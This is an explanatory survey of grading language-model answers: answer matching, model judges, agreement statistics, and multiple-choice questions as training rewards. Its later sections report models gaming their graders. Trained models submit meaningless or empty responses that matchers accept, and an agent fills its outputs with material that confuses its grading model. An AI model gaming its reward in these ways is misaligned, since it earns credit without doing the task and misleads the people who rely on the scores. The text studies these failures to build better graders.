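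In an MMLU-Pro question about the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas expands, the reference answer is 0, because the surroundings lose exactly as much entropy as the gas gains. Without the options, Gemma 3 27B calculated the change for the gas alone and answered 2.89 J/K. A matcher needs no physics to reject this, since 2.89 isn't 0. A model judge, which grades without a reference answer, would have to recognize that "total" includes the surroundings. It could easily accept Gemma's answer, because Gemma used the right formula for the gas.

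### Comparing text and formulas

The simplest automatic method accepts an answer only if its text matches the reference exactly. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, compared this method with human grading on 141 answers to factual questions. It accepted none of the 26 wrong answers but rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones. Accepting any answer that contained the reference text reduced the number of correct answers rejected to 19 but let through two wrong answers.

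Exact comparison can also show a decline that hasn't happened. *SanSi* (2026) describes models that learned during training to write longer answers, such as "Dr. Socrates (1935)" where the reference was "Dr. Socrates". With one version of the training, the exact-match score fell from 32.5% to 9.6%, while the share of answers that a more flexible grader accepted went from 37.0% to 37.5%.

Symbolic checkers for mathematics use the rules of algebra to recognise equal expressions. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular ones. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on the hardest of four problem sets. They can fail to match 3 hours with 180 minutes, or an angle of 0.5π with 90°. They also did worse on answers from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers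 are harder to compare.

A checker's settings also affect how many correct answers it accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, cites an audit that rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms. Common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites, depending on the settings.

A language model isn't always a better grader than text comparison, which does better when each question has a long list of accepted wordings. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025), people checked the grading of 100 answers to trivia questions that had such lists. Two language models tended to reject correct answers and a third tended to accept wrong ones, but text comparison showed neither bias.

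### Scott's pi

To compare grading methods, researchers need to know how often each one agrees with the true grade. The raw percentage of agreement can mislead. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, a grader that marks every answer correct without checking it will agree with the true grade 70% of the time.

Scott's pi corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

π = (P₀ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

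P₀ is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If the graders mark shares p and q of the answers correct, and m is the average of p and q, then:

Pₑ = m² + (1 − m)²

Suppose a model gives 100 free answers, of which 50 are truly correct. On the same questions in multiple-choice form, it gets 80 right, and the two results agree on 66 questions. Then m is (0.5 + 0.8)/2, or 0.65, and Pₑ is 0.65² + 0.35², or 0.545. Scott's pi is therefore (0.66 − 0.545)/(1 − 0.545), or about 0.25. It is this low because chance alone would produce agreement on 54 or 55 questions.

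Given the totals, the model must have chosen the right option on 32 questions that it answered wrongly in its own words, and the wrong option on only two that it had answered correctly.

Cohen's kappa, a more common measure, gives 0.32 for the same example. It calculates chance agreement from each grader's own rate of marking answers correct instead of the average rate, so it gives a higher score than Scott's pi to a method that marks far too many answers correct. Chandak and colleagues chose Scott's pi for this reason. The grader that marks everything correct gets a pi of −0.18 when 70% of the answers are correct.

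### Results on mathematics

Chandak and colleagues first tested the methods on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Qwen2.5 7B answered them, and a symbolic checker supplied the true grades. An existing multiple-choice version of the problems allowed a direct comparison.

They also tried two forms of multiple choice that don't show the options side by side. In option-by-option verification, the model gets the question with one option at a time and labels that option correct or incorrect. It scores only if it labels every option correctly, so with four options, random answers would succeed one time in 16. In likelihood scoring, as in Hangya and colleagues' tests of small models, a program picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, without showing the model the list.

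| Grading method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Likelihood of each option | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Option-by-option verification | 0.43 |
| Model judge (DeepSeek V3) | 0.72 |
| Answer matching (Qwen3 1.7B) | 0.97 |
| Answer matching (DeepSeek V3) | 0.98 |

Access to the reference answer affected grading accuracy far more than model size did. Without the reference, DeepSeek V3 graded much less accurately than the small Qwen matcher, even though it has 671 billion parameters, about 400 times as many. With the reference, it did slightly better than the small model.

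Option-by-option verification put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to answer matching's estimate of about 52%. But with both rates near one half, a pi of 0.43 means that verification disagreed with the true grade on more than a quarter of the questions. The averages were close because the wrong answers it accepted nearly balanced the correct answers it rejected. Verification might therefore be acceptable for estimating an average score, but it would often misidentify which problems a model can't solve.

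The very low figure for likelihood scoring can be consistent with Hangya and colleagues' finding that such scores rank small base models fairly well, because a ranking can be accurate despite many errors on individual questions. Qwen2.5 7B also normally works through a problem before answering, which likelihood scoring prevents.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to all three forms of multiple choice. The judge and the matchers graded the same answers as the symbolic checker, but a multiple-choice result comes from a separate attempt at the problem. A model that solves a problem on one attempt may fail on the next, so even two sets of free answers wouldn't agree perfectly. Random variation between attempts can't explain the whole difference, because it should produce errors in both directions. For ordinary multiple choice, 85% of the errors were questions the model got right only when it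 could see the options.

Other language models have graded mathematics much less accurately. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model checking answers to MATH problems accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. A test maker can't assume a new matcher will work as well as those in the table, so the audit in the fourth step is essential.

### Results on written answers

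Symbolic checkers can't supply the true grades for MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, because many of the answers are in ordinary language. Two of the researchers therefore hand-graded responses from GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 32B. For MMLU-Pro, they graded 800 responses, with each model answering a different 200 questions. For GPQA-Diamond, they graded 792 responses, with all four models answering the same 198 questions.

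The graders worked separately and used web searches and calculators. They spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro question and five on each GPQA-Diamond question, which came with four responses. They could accept a numerical answer only if it was within 1% of the reference. Chandak and colleagues based their results on the questions that both graders had judged suitable for free answers, which were the same 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond used in the ranking comparison.

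The larger DeepSeek and Llama matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and the small Qwen3 models came close. Model judges did worse, and ordinary multiple choice and option-by-option verification did worse still. When DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini acted as judges, more than 80% of their errors were answers they accepted but the human rejected.

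### Cost

Chandak and colleagues found that testing 17 models on free answers cost no more than testing them on multiple choice, even with DeepSeek V3 run on every answer as the matcher. The total cost was lower with Llama 4 Scout, the matcher that agreed most closely with the human graders.

Most of the cost comes from the text that the tested models write, and all 17 wrote more when they saw options. They typically solved the problem first and then looked for their answer in the list. If it wasn't there, they tried again or went through the options one by one. In the entropy question, a model that arrives at 2.89 J/K won't find it among the ten options and has to keep working, whereas without options it would give that wrong answer and stop.

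These savings apply to models that reason before they choose. Multiple choice still takes less compute with the method used for MMLU, which reads off the most likely letter and needs no written answer. The human audit also takes extra work, although a test maker can reuse the graded sample to check later matchers.

### Which questions the results cover

To filter the questions, DeepSeek V3 rated how well each of MMLU-Pro's roughly 12,000 questions would work without its options, and 5,500 passed. The researchers drew 800 of these from across the subjects, and the human graders approved 493. If the 800 were typical, only about 28% of the original test would remain after both steps. Filtering removed 36% of GPQA-Diamond's questions.

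The emphasis on science and engineering questions also favours the matchers, because many answers in those subjects are numbers or standard terms, which are easiest to match. The near-human agreement therefore applies only to questions that suit the method.

"Near-human" here means only that a model can compare a response with a reference answer about as well as a person can. The human graders weren't experts in every subject, so they relied on the reference answers, as the matcher did. If a reference answer is wrong, the matcher and the human will both give the wrong grade, and this will count as agreement.

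This also puts the model judges at a disadvantage, because a judge that correctly accepts an answer the reference doesn't cover is marked wrong. Some of the apparent false acceptances may therefore have been correct, although the filter for questions with a single answer should have kept these to a minority.

### Vague answers and multiple answers

A matcher needs a rule for answers that are less precise than the reference. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of questions about statutes, compared a language model's grading with that of two people. The model wrongly rejected 10.8% of all the answers, often ones that were consistent with the official answer but less specific, and wrongly accepted only 0.9%. Its grades would therefore give an accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 72.0% from the human grades. The model and human grades agreed on 88.3% of answers. This works out to a Scott's pi of about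 0.74, little better than the judge without references achieved on mathematics.

Numbers raise the same problem. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) graded the same answers ten times to find those that a grader marked inconsistently. One question asked how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify in an hour. The reference answer was 200, and a model answered that she could classify three a minute, or 180 an hour. Whether 180 is close enough depends on what the question writer wanted to test, and the matcher lacks that information unless someone supplies it.

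Haas and colleagues therefore replaced single numbers with acceptable ranges. For the longitude of Lilongwe, for example, any answer between 33.7586 and 33.8022 now counts as correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions.

A model might also try to score by listing several answers, such as "0 or 2.89 J/K". *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the original SimpleQA test, allows hedging if the response includes the whole reference answer. In one example from its grading instructions, 115k, 120k and 124k are correct, 113k is wrong, and "around 100k" counts as not attempting the question. Such detailed rules make grading more consistent, but a rule that accepts any response containing the reference answer would also accept a long list of guesses. A test maker can prevent this by asking for one final answer and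 rejecting responses that give more.

Some questions have several correct answers. The test maker can list them as references, but this works only if the list is short and complete.

### Incomplete and wrong reference answers

Incomplete references cause most of the grading errors in some tests. Feng and colleagues examined 624 answers that a language model had graded against lists of reference answers. The model wrongly accepted five and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the lists left out correct answers.

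The proposed remedy, FactForm, can grade an answer as correct even if it doesn't match a reference. A language model first searches Wikipedia using only the question, so the answer being graded can't influence which evidence it finds. An answer that matches a reference normally earns full credit. If it doesn't match, the grader judges it by the retrieved facts. If those don't settle the matter, the grader relies on its own knowledge and can give partial credit.

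Feng and colleagues tested this on 384 answers that people had labelled by looking up the facts. Correct answers lost 19.8% of the credit they deserved with a matcher that used only the references, and 8.2% with FactForm. But FactForm gave more credit to wrong answers, 7.3% compared with 2.7%, so which grader is better depends on which error does more harm.

References can also be wrong or ambiguous. When Haas and colleagues checked 1,218 SimpleQA questions against other sources, they removed 145 (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed, and they corrected others.

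A language model that grades answers against a reference may ignore the reference when it is wrong. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and told 13 language models to grade by the reference provided. For each question, the models graded one answer that agreed with the new reference and one that agreed with the old. On the science questions in SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the researchers drew the replacements at random from other answers. Rejecting every answer would have scored 50%. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

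The cause seems to be a conflict between the replacement answer and what the model has learned. The fall nearly disappeared when the two matched. Giving more detailed instructions or asking the model to reason first didn't solve the problem.

GPT-4o was right in one sense, since it did not accept false answers, but the same behavior could lead a matcher to reject a true answer about a recent event because it had learned an older fact. This behavior also makes scores hard to interpret, because some grades would depend on the reference and others on what the matcher had learned. With the original references, all the models in the main results graded more than 84% of answers correctly, and most graded well over 90%, so the problem matters mainly for tests with errors, recent facts or fictional material.

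### Matchers under pressure

A matcher that grades a fixed set of answers accurately may still fail when a model is trained to satisfy it. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training makes it more likely to give answers like those the grader rewards. If the grader consistently accepts some kind of bad answer, the model may learn to give it more often. Chandak and colleagues didn't test their matchers this way. They suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside matcher scores, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only with the matcher.

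Huang and colleagues ran this kind of test while training Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics. A symbolic checker graded each answer first, and a small language model then regraded the answers the checker had rejected. At first this helped, and the trained model averaged 57.3% on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.0% when the symbolic checker was used alone.

The researchers then trained the small matcher to grade more accurately. On a fixed set of difficult answers, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and wrongly accepted fewer answers for each one it rightly accepted. But after about 450 steps of reinforcement learning, the rewards jumped while the quality of the answers, as graded by GPT-4o, fell steeply. The model had learned to submit meaningless responses that the matcher accepted. The model's best average score was 55.6%, barely above the result with the symbolic checker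 alone.

A different matcher, which gave a verdict without writing out its reasoning, stayed reliable throughout training, with rewards within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a misleading response more opportunity to influence the verdict. This matcher was also more accurate on the fixed set, so a matcher can be both accurate and hard to game, but accuracy alone doesn't guarantee resistance to gaming.

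The survey by Gupta and Joshi, which covers many studies, similarly finds that random grading errors mostly slow learning down. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without errors. It finds that errors a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. In another experiment, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers that the grader accepted. Nearly all of these studies trained Qwen models, so the exact figures may not apply to other models.

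Adding more graders may not help much, because language models often make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading model judges together provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

Agents, which act through software tools, can also find weaknesses in a grading model. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent in training learned to fill its outputs with material that confused the grading model. The researchers added a check on output style, which stopped the problem in later runs.

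Training with a matcher can nevertheless work. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) trained models on about 50,000 questions about news events, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date. One small matcher graded answers during training, and a different model graded the final test. The two agreed on about 97% of answers, and a manual check found that their grades were right at least 95% of the time. Training raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 25 percentage points. Because a different matcher graded the test, this gain is unlikely to have come merely from exploiting the first matcher's errors. The answers were usually one to three words long and never numbers, which avoids many of the answers that are hard to grade.

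### What a reference adds in training

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared graders with and without reference answers in 814 training runs. Two small models were trained to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". At its default setting, a Qwen judge without references accepted 70–80% of the models' original answers, many of them wrong. The models trained with this judge learned to answer every question.

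A stricter judge instead rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. After training, Llama 3.1 8B said "I don't know" to 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had previously answered correctly. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it still gave the right answer 94% of the time. When the same judge was given the reference answers, the trained model refused none of these questions.

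Training with references improved the models' answers to other questions surprisingly little, though. It corrected about one more answer per hundred new questions than training that used no outside knowledge. Yue and Vance also rewarded a model for giving the answer it had given most often before training, and for abstaining when its earlier answers disagreed. This method needed neither references nor a judge, and on average it worked almost as well as training with an answer key. But Llama still refused 11% of the questions about former capitals that it could answer, compared with 2% after training with the answer key. In this experiment, references helped mainly by preventing the model from learning the grader's mistaken doubts.

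### Tasks that need another grader

Answer matching is the wrong method when a task has many different correct answers. If the task is to write down an odd number and the reference is 7, a response of 9 doesn't match, even though anyone can verify that it is odd.

The problem is worse when the answer is a network. Suppose a model has to draw a network in which the shortest route between two marked points has three links. A program can check the answer quickly by finding the shortest route. To grade by matching, the test maker would need a reference for every suitable network, and there are infinitely many. The matcher would then have to decide whether the response had the same structure as any of them, which can be very hard for large networks.

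Proofs, programs and summaries also have too many correct versions to be graded by matching them to a reference answer, so graders need the methods described earlier, such as formal proof checkers, software tests and rubrics. With a rubric, someone still has to judge whether the answer meets each criterion.

If that judge is weak, the model being trained can learn to exploit it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used two models to grade long medical and scientific answers during training, then compared their grades with those of a panel of stronger models. At the start, GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel on 76–82% of judgements and GPT-OSS 120B on 92%. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, the training rewards rose sharply, but the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. With GPT-OSS 120B, the rewards and the panel's scores rose together. The panel could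 be wrong, but the difference suggests that much of the apparent progress under the weaker grader wasn't real.

Matching can still help when a long answer contains a short conclusion. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model trained with a general model judge soon earned high rewards while its performance got worse. The researchers got better results by checking the final answer separately and using a rubric for the explanation. They weighted the final answer so that a response could generally earn more than half the reward only if its conclusion was correct.

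## Using multiple-choice questions as a training reward

Open-ended answers need a grader, and a model in training may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. Developers can avoid this by training on multiple-choice questions, where a simple rule checks the model's letter against the answer key. This is a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model when an automatic rule finds its answer correct. The rule never accepts a wrong letter, but it rewards a correct one even when the model reached it by bad reasoning.

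In an example from *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a question shows a photograph of a New Zealand actress and asks when she was born, with seven dates as options. The model's response mentions that New Zealand's national holiday falls on 6 February, then rules out dates in June and July as "too close to the New Year". It then gives 5 July 1984, which is correct. The reasoning makes no sense, but the answer would earn the full reward in training. Guo and colleagues call such a reward spurious.

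### Why a lucky answer does more harm in training

On a test, a lucky answer adds a point to the score and has no further effect. In training, it changes how the model will answer later questions. Most of the studies below use a method called GRPO, in which the model answers each question several times. Training then makes the attempts that earned more than the group's average more likely, and the others less likely. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CrossThink*, give the size of the push on each attempt as:

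push = (r − mean reward)/(standard deviation of the rewards)

Here r is the attempt's own reward, which is 1 or 0.

Suppose a model answers a four-option question eight times, earning 1 for the right letter and 0 for a wrong one. One attempt solves the problem properly, three reach the right letter by faulty reasoning, and four choose a wrong letter. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each rewarded attempt a weight of +1 and each of the others −1. Training therefore reinforces the three faulty lines of reasoning as strongly as the sound one.

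Without options, the three faulty attempts would probably have ended in wrong answers. Only the sound attempt would then earn a reward, and its push would be (1 − 0.125)/0.33, or about +2.6. The other seven would each get a push of about −0.4.

As with grading errors, lucky guesses mostly add noise, but training can strengthen a habit that beats chance, such as picking the longest option. A model may also learn to skip the reasoning and go straight to an answer. Guo and colleagues cite Med-RLVR, an experiment on medical questions in which this happened.

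### How often faulty reasoning earns a reward

Guo and colleagues separate these two kinds of luck in a formula for the chance that a model picks the key after faulty reasoning:

P(correct choice after faulty reasoning) = (1 − λ)s + λ/n

A model whose reasoning is faulty can still pick the correct option, with probability λ/n + (1 − λ)s. Here n is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing, from 0 (never) to 1 (always), and s is the chance that the model picks the correct option when some preference among the options guides it instead. Multiplying this probability by the share of attempts with faulty reasoning gives the overall rate of spurious rewards.

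If the model misreads the earlier case of the heavy drinker who lacks thiamine and then guesses blindly half the time, λ is 0.5. If the three distractors are vitamins that nobody associates with alcohol, the model may still lean towards thiamine, so s might be 0.8. The chance of a correct choice is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5/4, or 0.525. With distractors that match common misunderstandings, s might be only 0.2, which lowers the chance to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5/4, or 0.225. If 40% of the model's attempts contain faulty reasoning, 21% of all attempts earn a spurious reward with the weak distractors and 9% with the strong ones.

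The same invented values of λ and s give these results for other numbers of options:

| Distractors | 2 options | 4 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (s = 0.8) | 0.65 | 0.525 | 0.45 |
| Strong (s = 0.2) | 0.35 | 0.225 | 0.15 |

Adding options shrinks only the formula's blind-guessing term, so a question with one strong distractor can produce fewer spurious rewards than a question with nine weak ones. In practice, s would also change as options are added, because each new distractor might mislead the model. Guo and colleagues don't estimate λ or s for any real model, so the formula helps in thinking about the problem but can't predict how often spurious rewards occur.

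### Changing the number of options

To test the effect of n, Guo and colleagues took 8,004 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro and made versions with two, four, six and eight options by dropping distractors at random. They trained separate copies of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B, on each version, then tested every copy on 1,413 new questions in all five formats. They later repeated part of the experiment with a larger model, Qwen2.5 14B. The table gives accuracy at the two extremes.

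| Model | Options in training | Two-option test | Ten-option test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 80.3% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 77.0% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 2 | 77.6% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 10 | 68.7% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | untrained | 81.9% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2 | 86.1% | 62.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10 | 83.8% | 67.9% |

Models generally did best when the test questions had about as many options as their training questions. An exact match gave Llama its best score on each of the five tests, and Qwen2 7B its best score on three of them. Training on two-option questions raised the 14B model's score by more than four points on two-option questions, but by only 0.3 points on ten-option questions about the same subject matter.

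Part of the reason is that training on two options also taught models to favor certain letters, which has nothing to do with the subject. Guo and colleagues spread the correct answers evenly over the letters A to J and recorded which letters the models chose. Models trained on two options picked A and B too often, presumably because training had never rewarded any other letter. Models trained on ten options spread their choices almost evenly.

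Training on questions with more options didn't reliably make a better model. Llama averaged 63.1% across the five tests after two-option training and between 65.5% and 66.1% after training on the other four formats. Qwen2 7B averaged between 57.2% and 59.2%, with no clear trend. Training on an equal mixture of all five formats came close to the best single format for both models, so it is a sensible choice for a developer who doesn't know which format the model will be given.

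If the training questions have too few options, the model can write more itself. Guo and colleagues had each model expand two-option questions to ten options, then trained it on them. This raised Llama's score on the ten-option test from 52.4% to 56.1% and Qwen2's from 46.7% to 50.7%. Qwen2 scored slightly lower, 50.1%, with the original ten options. Wrong options written by much larger models worked about as well as the models' own.

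Guo and colleagues advise developers to train models on questions with the same number of options as the test. That is good advice for preparing a model for a particular multiple-choice exam, but most people who use a chatbot don't give it options, and this experiment didn't include a free-answer test.

### Removing the strong distractors

Guo and colleagues then kept the number of options at two and varied the strength of the single distractor. They ranked the nine distractors in each MMLU-Pro question by how often the model chose each one when it answered wrongly. They trained models on questions that kept the weakest distractor, the strongest or a random one, and tested them on ten-option questions.

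| Distractor kept | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| Random | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| Strongest | 53.2% | 47.0% |

Compared with random distractors, weak ones lowered scores by three points for Llama and almost seven for Qwen2, while the strongest raised them by less than a point. A developer therefore gains much more by removing weak distractors than by searching for the best one. When DeepSeek V3.1, a far larger model, picked the strongest distractors, both models did slightly worse than with random ones, which suggests that a distractor has to be one the model being trained is likely to choose.

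Spurious rewards may not fully explain the harm. With the weakest distractors, the share of questions the model answered correctly on every attempt rose quickly, and its responses became shorter. When all eight attempts at a question earn a reward, each reward equals the group average, so the model learns nothing from that question. Weak distractors could therefore harm training by rewarding bad reasoning or by making the questions too easy, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

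Guo and colleagues measured spurious rewards directly. DeepSeek V3.1 judged whether each response had the right answer and whether its reasoning was sound, and people then checked the judgements. Going from two options to ten on MMLU-Pro cut the share of responses with a spurious reward from 0.241 to 0.095. On MedQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions, using distractors from the team's curation procedure cut it from 0.260 to 0.110. The second comparison used only 200 pairs of responses, but a fall that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

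Fewer spurious rewards didn't always produce a better model, though. Training with ten options produced spurious rewards at less than half the rate of training with two, but Qwen2's average over the five formats was almost the same (58.75% with ten options and 58.86% with two). Guo and colleagues pooled the rates for Qwen2 and Llama, so Qwen2's own rate may have fallen less than the pooled rate. Even so, the rate of spurious rewards seems to be a poor predictor of how much a model will gain from training.

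### What the curated options added

For the main test of their procedure, Guo and colleagues trained both models on MedQA and measured average accuracy on five medical tests. They compared the curated questions with the originals and with several short-answer versions. The best short-answer version contained only the questions that made sense without options, with the options removed.

| Training questions | Qwen2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
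|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 39.39% | 48.63% |
| Original options | 40.89% | 49.45% |
| No options | 40.89% | 50.91% |
| Curated options | 42.62% | 51.90% |

Guo and colleagues report an improvement of 3.23 points for Qwen2 and 3.27 for Llama, but those figures compare the trained models with untrained ones. Ordinary training on the original questions produced some of that improvement, and curation added 1.73 points for Qwen2 and 2.45 for Llama beyond it. Curation beat the best short-answer version by 1.73 points for Qwen2 and just under one point for Llama.

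Guo and colleagues also ran the training three times to check that the results were stable. The scores with curated options barely changed between runs. But the averages they report for training on the original questions, 39.33% and 48.59%, almost equal the untrained models' scores in the main results. Guo and colleagues may have mislabeled these averages or used the wrong model, so we can't tell from these runs whether the smaller gains are reliable. A separate experiment on law questions showed a lead of 2.7 points over ordinary training, but the test set had only about 100 questions.

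Four of the five medical tests are multiple choice, so most of the improvement is in choosing from listed options. The fifth, PubMedQA, has questions about research findings that are answered yes, no or maybe. Llama scored 77.6% on it after training on curated options, slightly below its untrained score of 78.0% and below its scores after training on the three short-answer versions, which ranged from 78.3% to 78.8%. Qwen2 did best with curated options, at 74.0%. Guo and colleagues suggest that Llama is more sensitive to the format of its training questions, which fits the results on the number of options. PubMedQA is a weak test of free answers, though, because the model still picks from three possibilities.

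The procedure is at least fast, taking about an hour and a half on the team's hardware, compared with 18 to 20 hours for the training itself. Each model could also write and test its own distractors.

### Turning a writing task into a choice

A developer can always remove the options from a medical exam question and grade the model's written answer against the correct one, but a request for a short story has no correct answer. Developers usually train models on such requests with a reward model, a separate model that has learned from people's preferences to score responses. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tried replacing most of that scoring with multiple choice in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*.

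They started from about 20,000 examples in existing preference data. Each example contains a request and two responses, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. The method works like this:

1. Put the two responses in random order and label them A and B.
2. Show the model the request and both responses, and ask which response is better.
3. Let the model reason, then read its final letter.
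4. Give a reward of 1 if the letter belongs to the preferred response, and 0 otherwise.

To avoid weak distractors, Zhang and colleagues dropped every pair that the model already judged correctly more than 85% of the time.

When they trained a model on these choices alone, its responses became much shorter. This isn't surprising, since the model only had to write some reasoning and the letter of its chosen answer, never a full story or email. To prevent this, they added some ordinary training, in which the model wrote full responses and a reward model scored them. This training used 5% of a set of about 20,000 prompts, or roughly 1,000, and its reward had a weight of 0.1.

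Zhang and colleagues tested the models on seven benchmarks covering conversation, creative writing and following instructions. The table gives the averages for their main model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which reasons before it answers. The prompts for the reward model came from either the preference data or a more varied general collection.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 32.66 |
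| Direct preference optimisation | 33.77 |
| Reward model, preference-data prompts | 33.85 |
| Choices plus 5% of the preference-data prompts | 35.60 |
| Reward model, general prompts | 37.47 |
| Choices plus 5% of the general prompts | 40.76 |

The best version beat full reward-model training by 3.29 points. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. Using the same pairs of responses but no multiple choice, it gained only about a point over the untrained model, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the preferences alone can't explain their result. They suggest that DPO teaches a model to imitate other models' text, whereas comparing two responses teaches it to reason about what makes one better.

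That explanation is plausible, but the small reward-model term makes it hard to test. Both versions with choices used the same multiple-choice questions. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the source of the extra prompts, the average rose from 35.60 to 40.76, even though there were only about 1,000 of these prompts and they had a small weight. The DPO run had no reward-model term. The study has no run with the 5% of prompts alone and gives no benchmark scores for the multiple-choice questions alone, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from choosing.

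The method's lead also varies across benchmarks and models. The benchmarks use different scales, and one, AlpacaEval, accounts for nearly half of the 3.29-point average lead. On a second reasoning model, with 8 billion parameters, the method led reward-model training by 2.30 points. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has no built-in reasoning, it led by only 0.50 points, and reward-model training was better on three of the seven benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues infer that a model needs strong reasoning to benefit from the method.

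The word "verifiable" in the paper's title also has a narrower meaning than it does in mathematics. Anyone can confirm that 17 × 24 is 408 by multiplying, but if the key is "response B is the better story", the rule checks only whether the model's answer matches a preference stored in the data. Whoever or whatever recorded that preference may have liked B because it was longer or more flattering, and the rule will then reward the model for favoring such responses. Replacing the reward model with a fixed key stops the model in training from gaining undeserved reward through clever wording, but the errors already in the preferences remain.

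### When choice training makes free answers worse

Liu and colleagues found a drawback of training with multiple-choice questions that a multiple-choice test would have missed. They trained the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can read images, on questions from ViRL, a collection of visual reasoning problems. They then tested the models on science, college subjects and real-world photographs, using a multiple-choice version and a rewritten version of each test.

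Their method for producing the rewritten versions, called ReVeL, sorts questions into four types:

- **Numbers.** The new question states the unit and the format, and a program compares the figures.
- **Keywords.** The answer key lists accepted wordings, such as "BMW" and "Bayerische Motoren Werke".
- **Short open answers.** One original stem was "Goya created this work while", followed by four options. The new version asks what professional position Goya held at the time. A language model grades the answer.
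- **Statements.** If the question depends on its options, each option becomes a statement, and the model has to mark every one as true or false.

The first, second and fourth types need no model to grade them, and they covered 72% to 96% of the questions, depending on the test. The table shows how training changed the average accuracy on the four tests.

| Training questions | 3B, choices | 3B, rewritten | 7B, choices | 7B, rewritten |
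|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 21.3% | 43.7% | 28.5% |
| Original multiple choice | 40.5% | 19.7% | 47.8% | 24.7% |
| Multiple choice plus ViRL's own open questions | 41.8% | 21.8% | 47.8% | 29.5% |
| Rewritten by ReVeL | 40.7% | 28.0% | 46.8% | 34.0% |

Training on multiple-choice questions raised the larger model's multiple-choice score by 4.1 points but lowered its score on the rewritten questions by 3.8 points. The training would have looked successful from the multiple-choice score alone. Training on the rewritten questions raised both scores, and on the multiple-choice tests it did almost as well as multiple-choice training.

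The extent of the damage from choice training is less certain. The 7B model's accuracy fell by more than six points on two of the four tests and by about one point on the other two. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues simply removed the options from questions that still made sense without them. On these questions, choice training lowered the 7B model's free-answer score on MMMU, a test of college subjects with images, from 21.4% to 17.1%. The 7B model lost 0.6 points on MMLU-Pro, compared with 6.6 on the rewritten version, and the 3B model lost less than a point on each test. The loss therefore depends heavily on how the test maker produces the free-answer questions.

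Some of the benefit of ReVeL may also come from practice with its formats. Training on rewritten questions teaches a model to give numbers in the requested units and to write lists of true and false, and the rewritten tests require both. Half of the questions in EMMA, the science test, became lists of true and false, and the 3B model's score on EMMA rose from 5.7% to 18.6% after training on rewritten questions, by far its largest improvement. The true-or-false questions also still show the options. If a model has learned that exactly one of five statements is true, it has a one in five chance of guessing the whole list, as in multiple choice.

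### What developers did with their own training data

According to Guo and colleagues, the teams behind Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from Moonshot AI, and Seed1.5-Thinking, from ByteDance, had already dropped or converted ordinary multiple-choice questions because they believed the format harmed training. ByteDance's report, *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), describes turning multiple-choice questions into fill-in-the-blank or short-answer ones to rule out guessing, and changing some mathematics problems so that their answers would be whole numbers.

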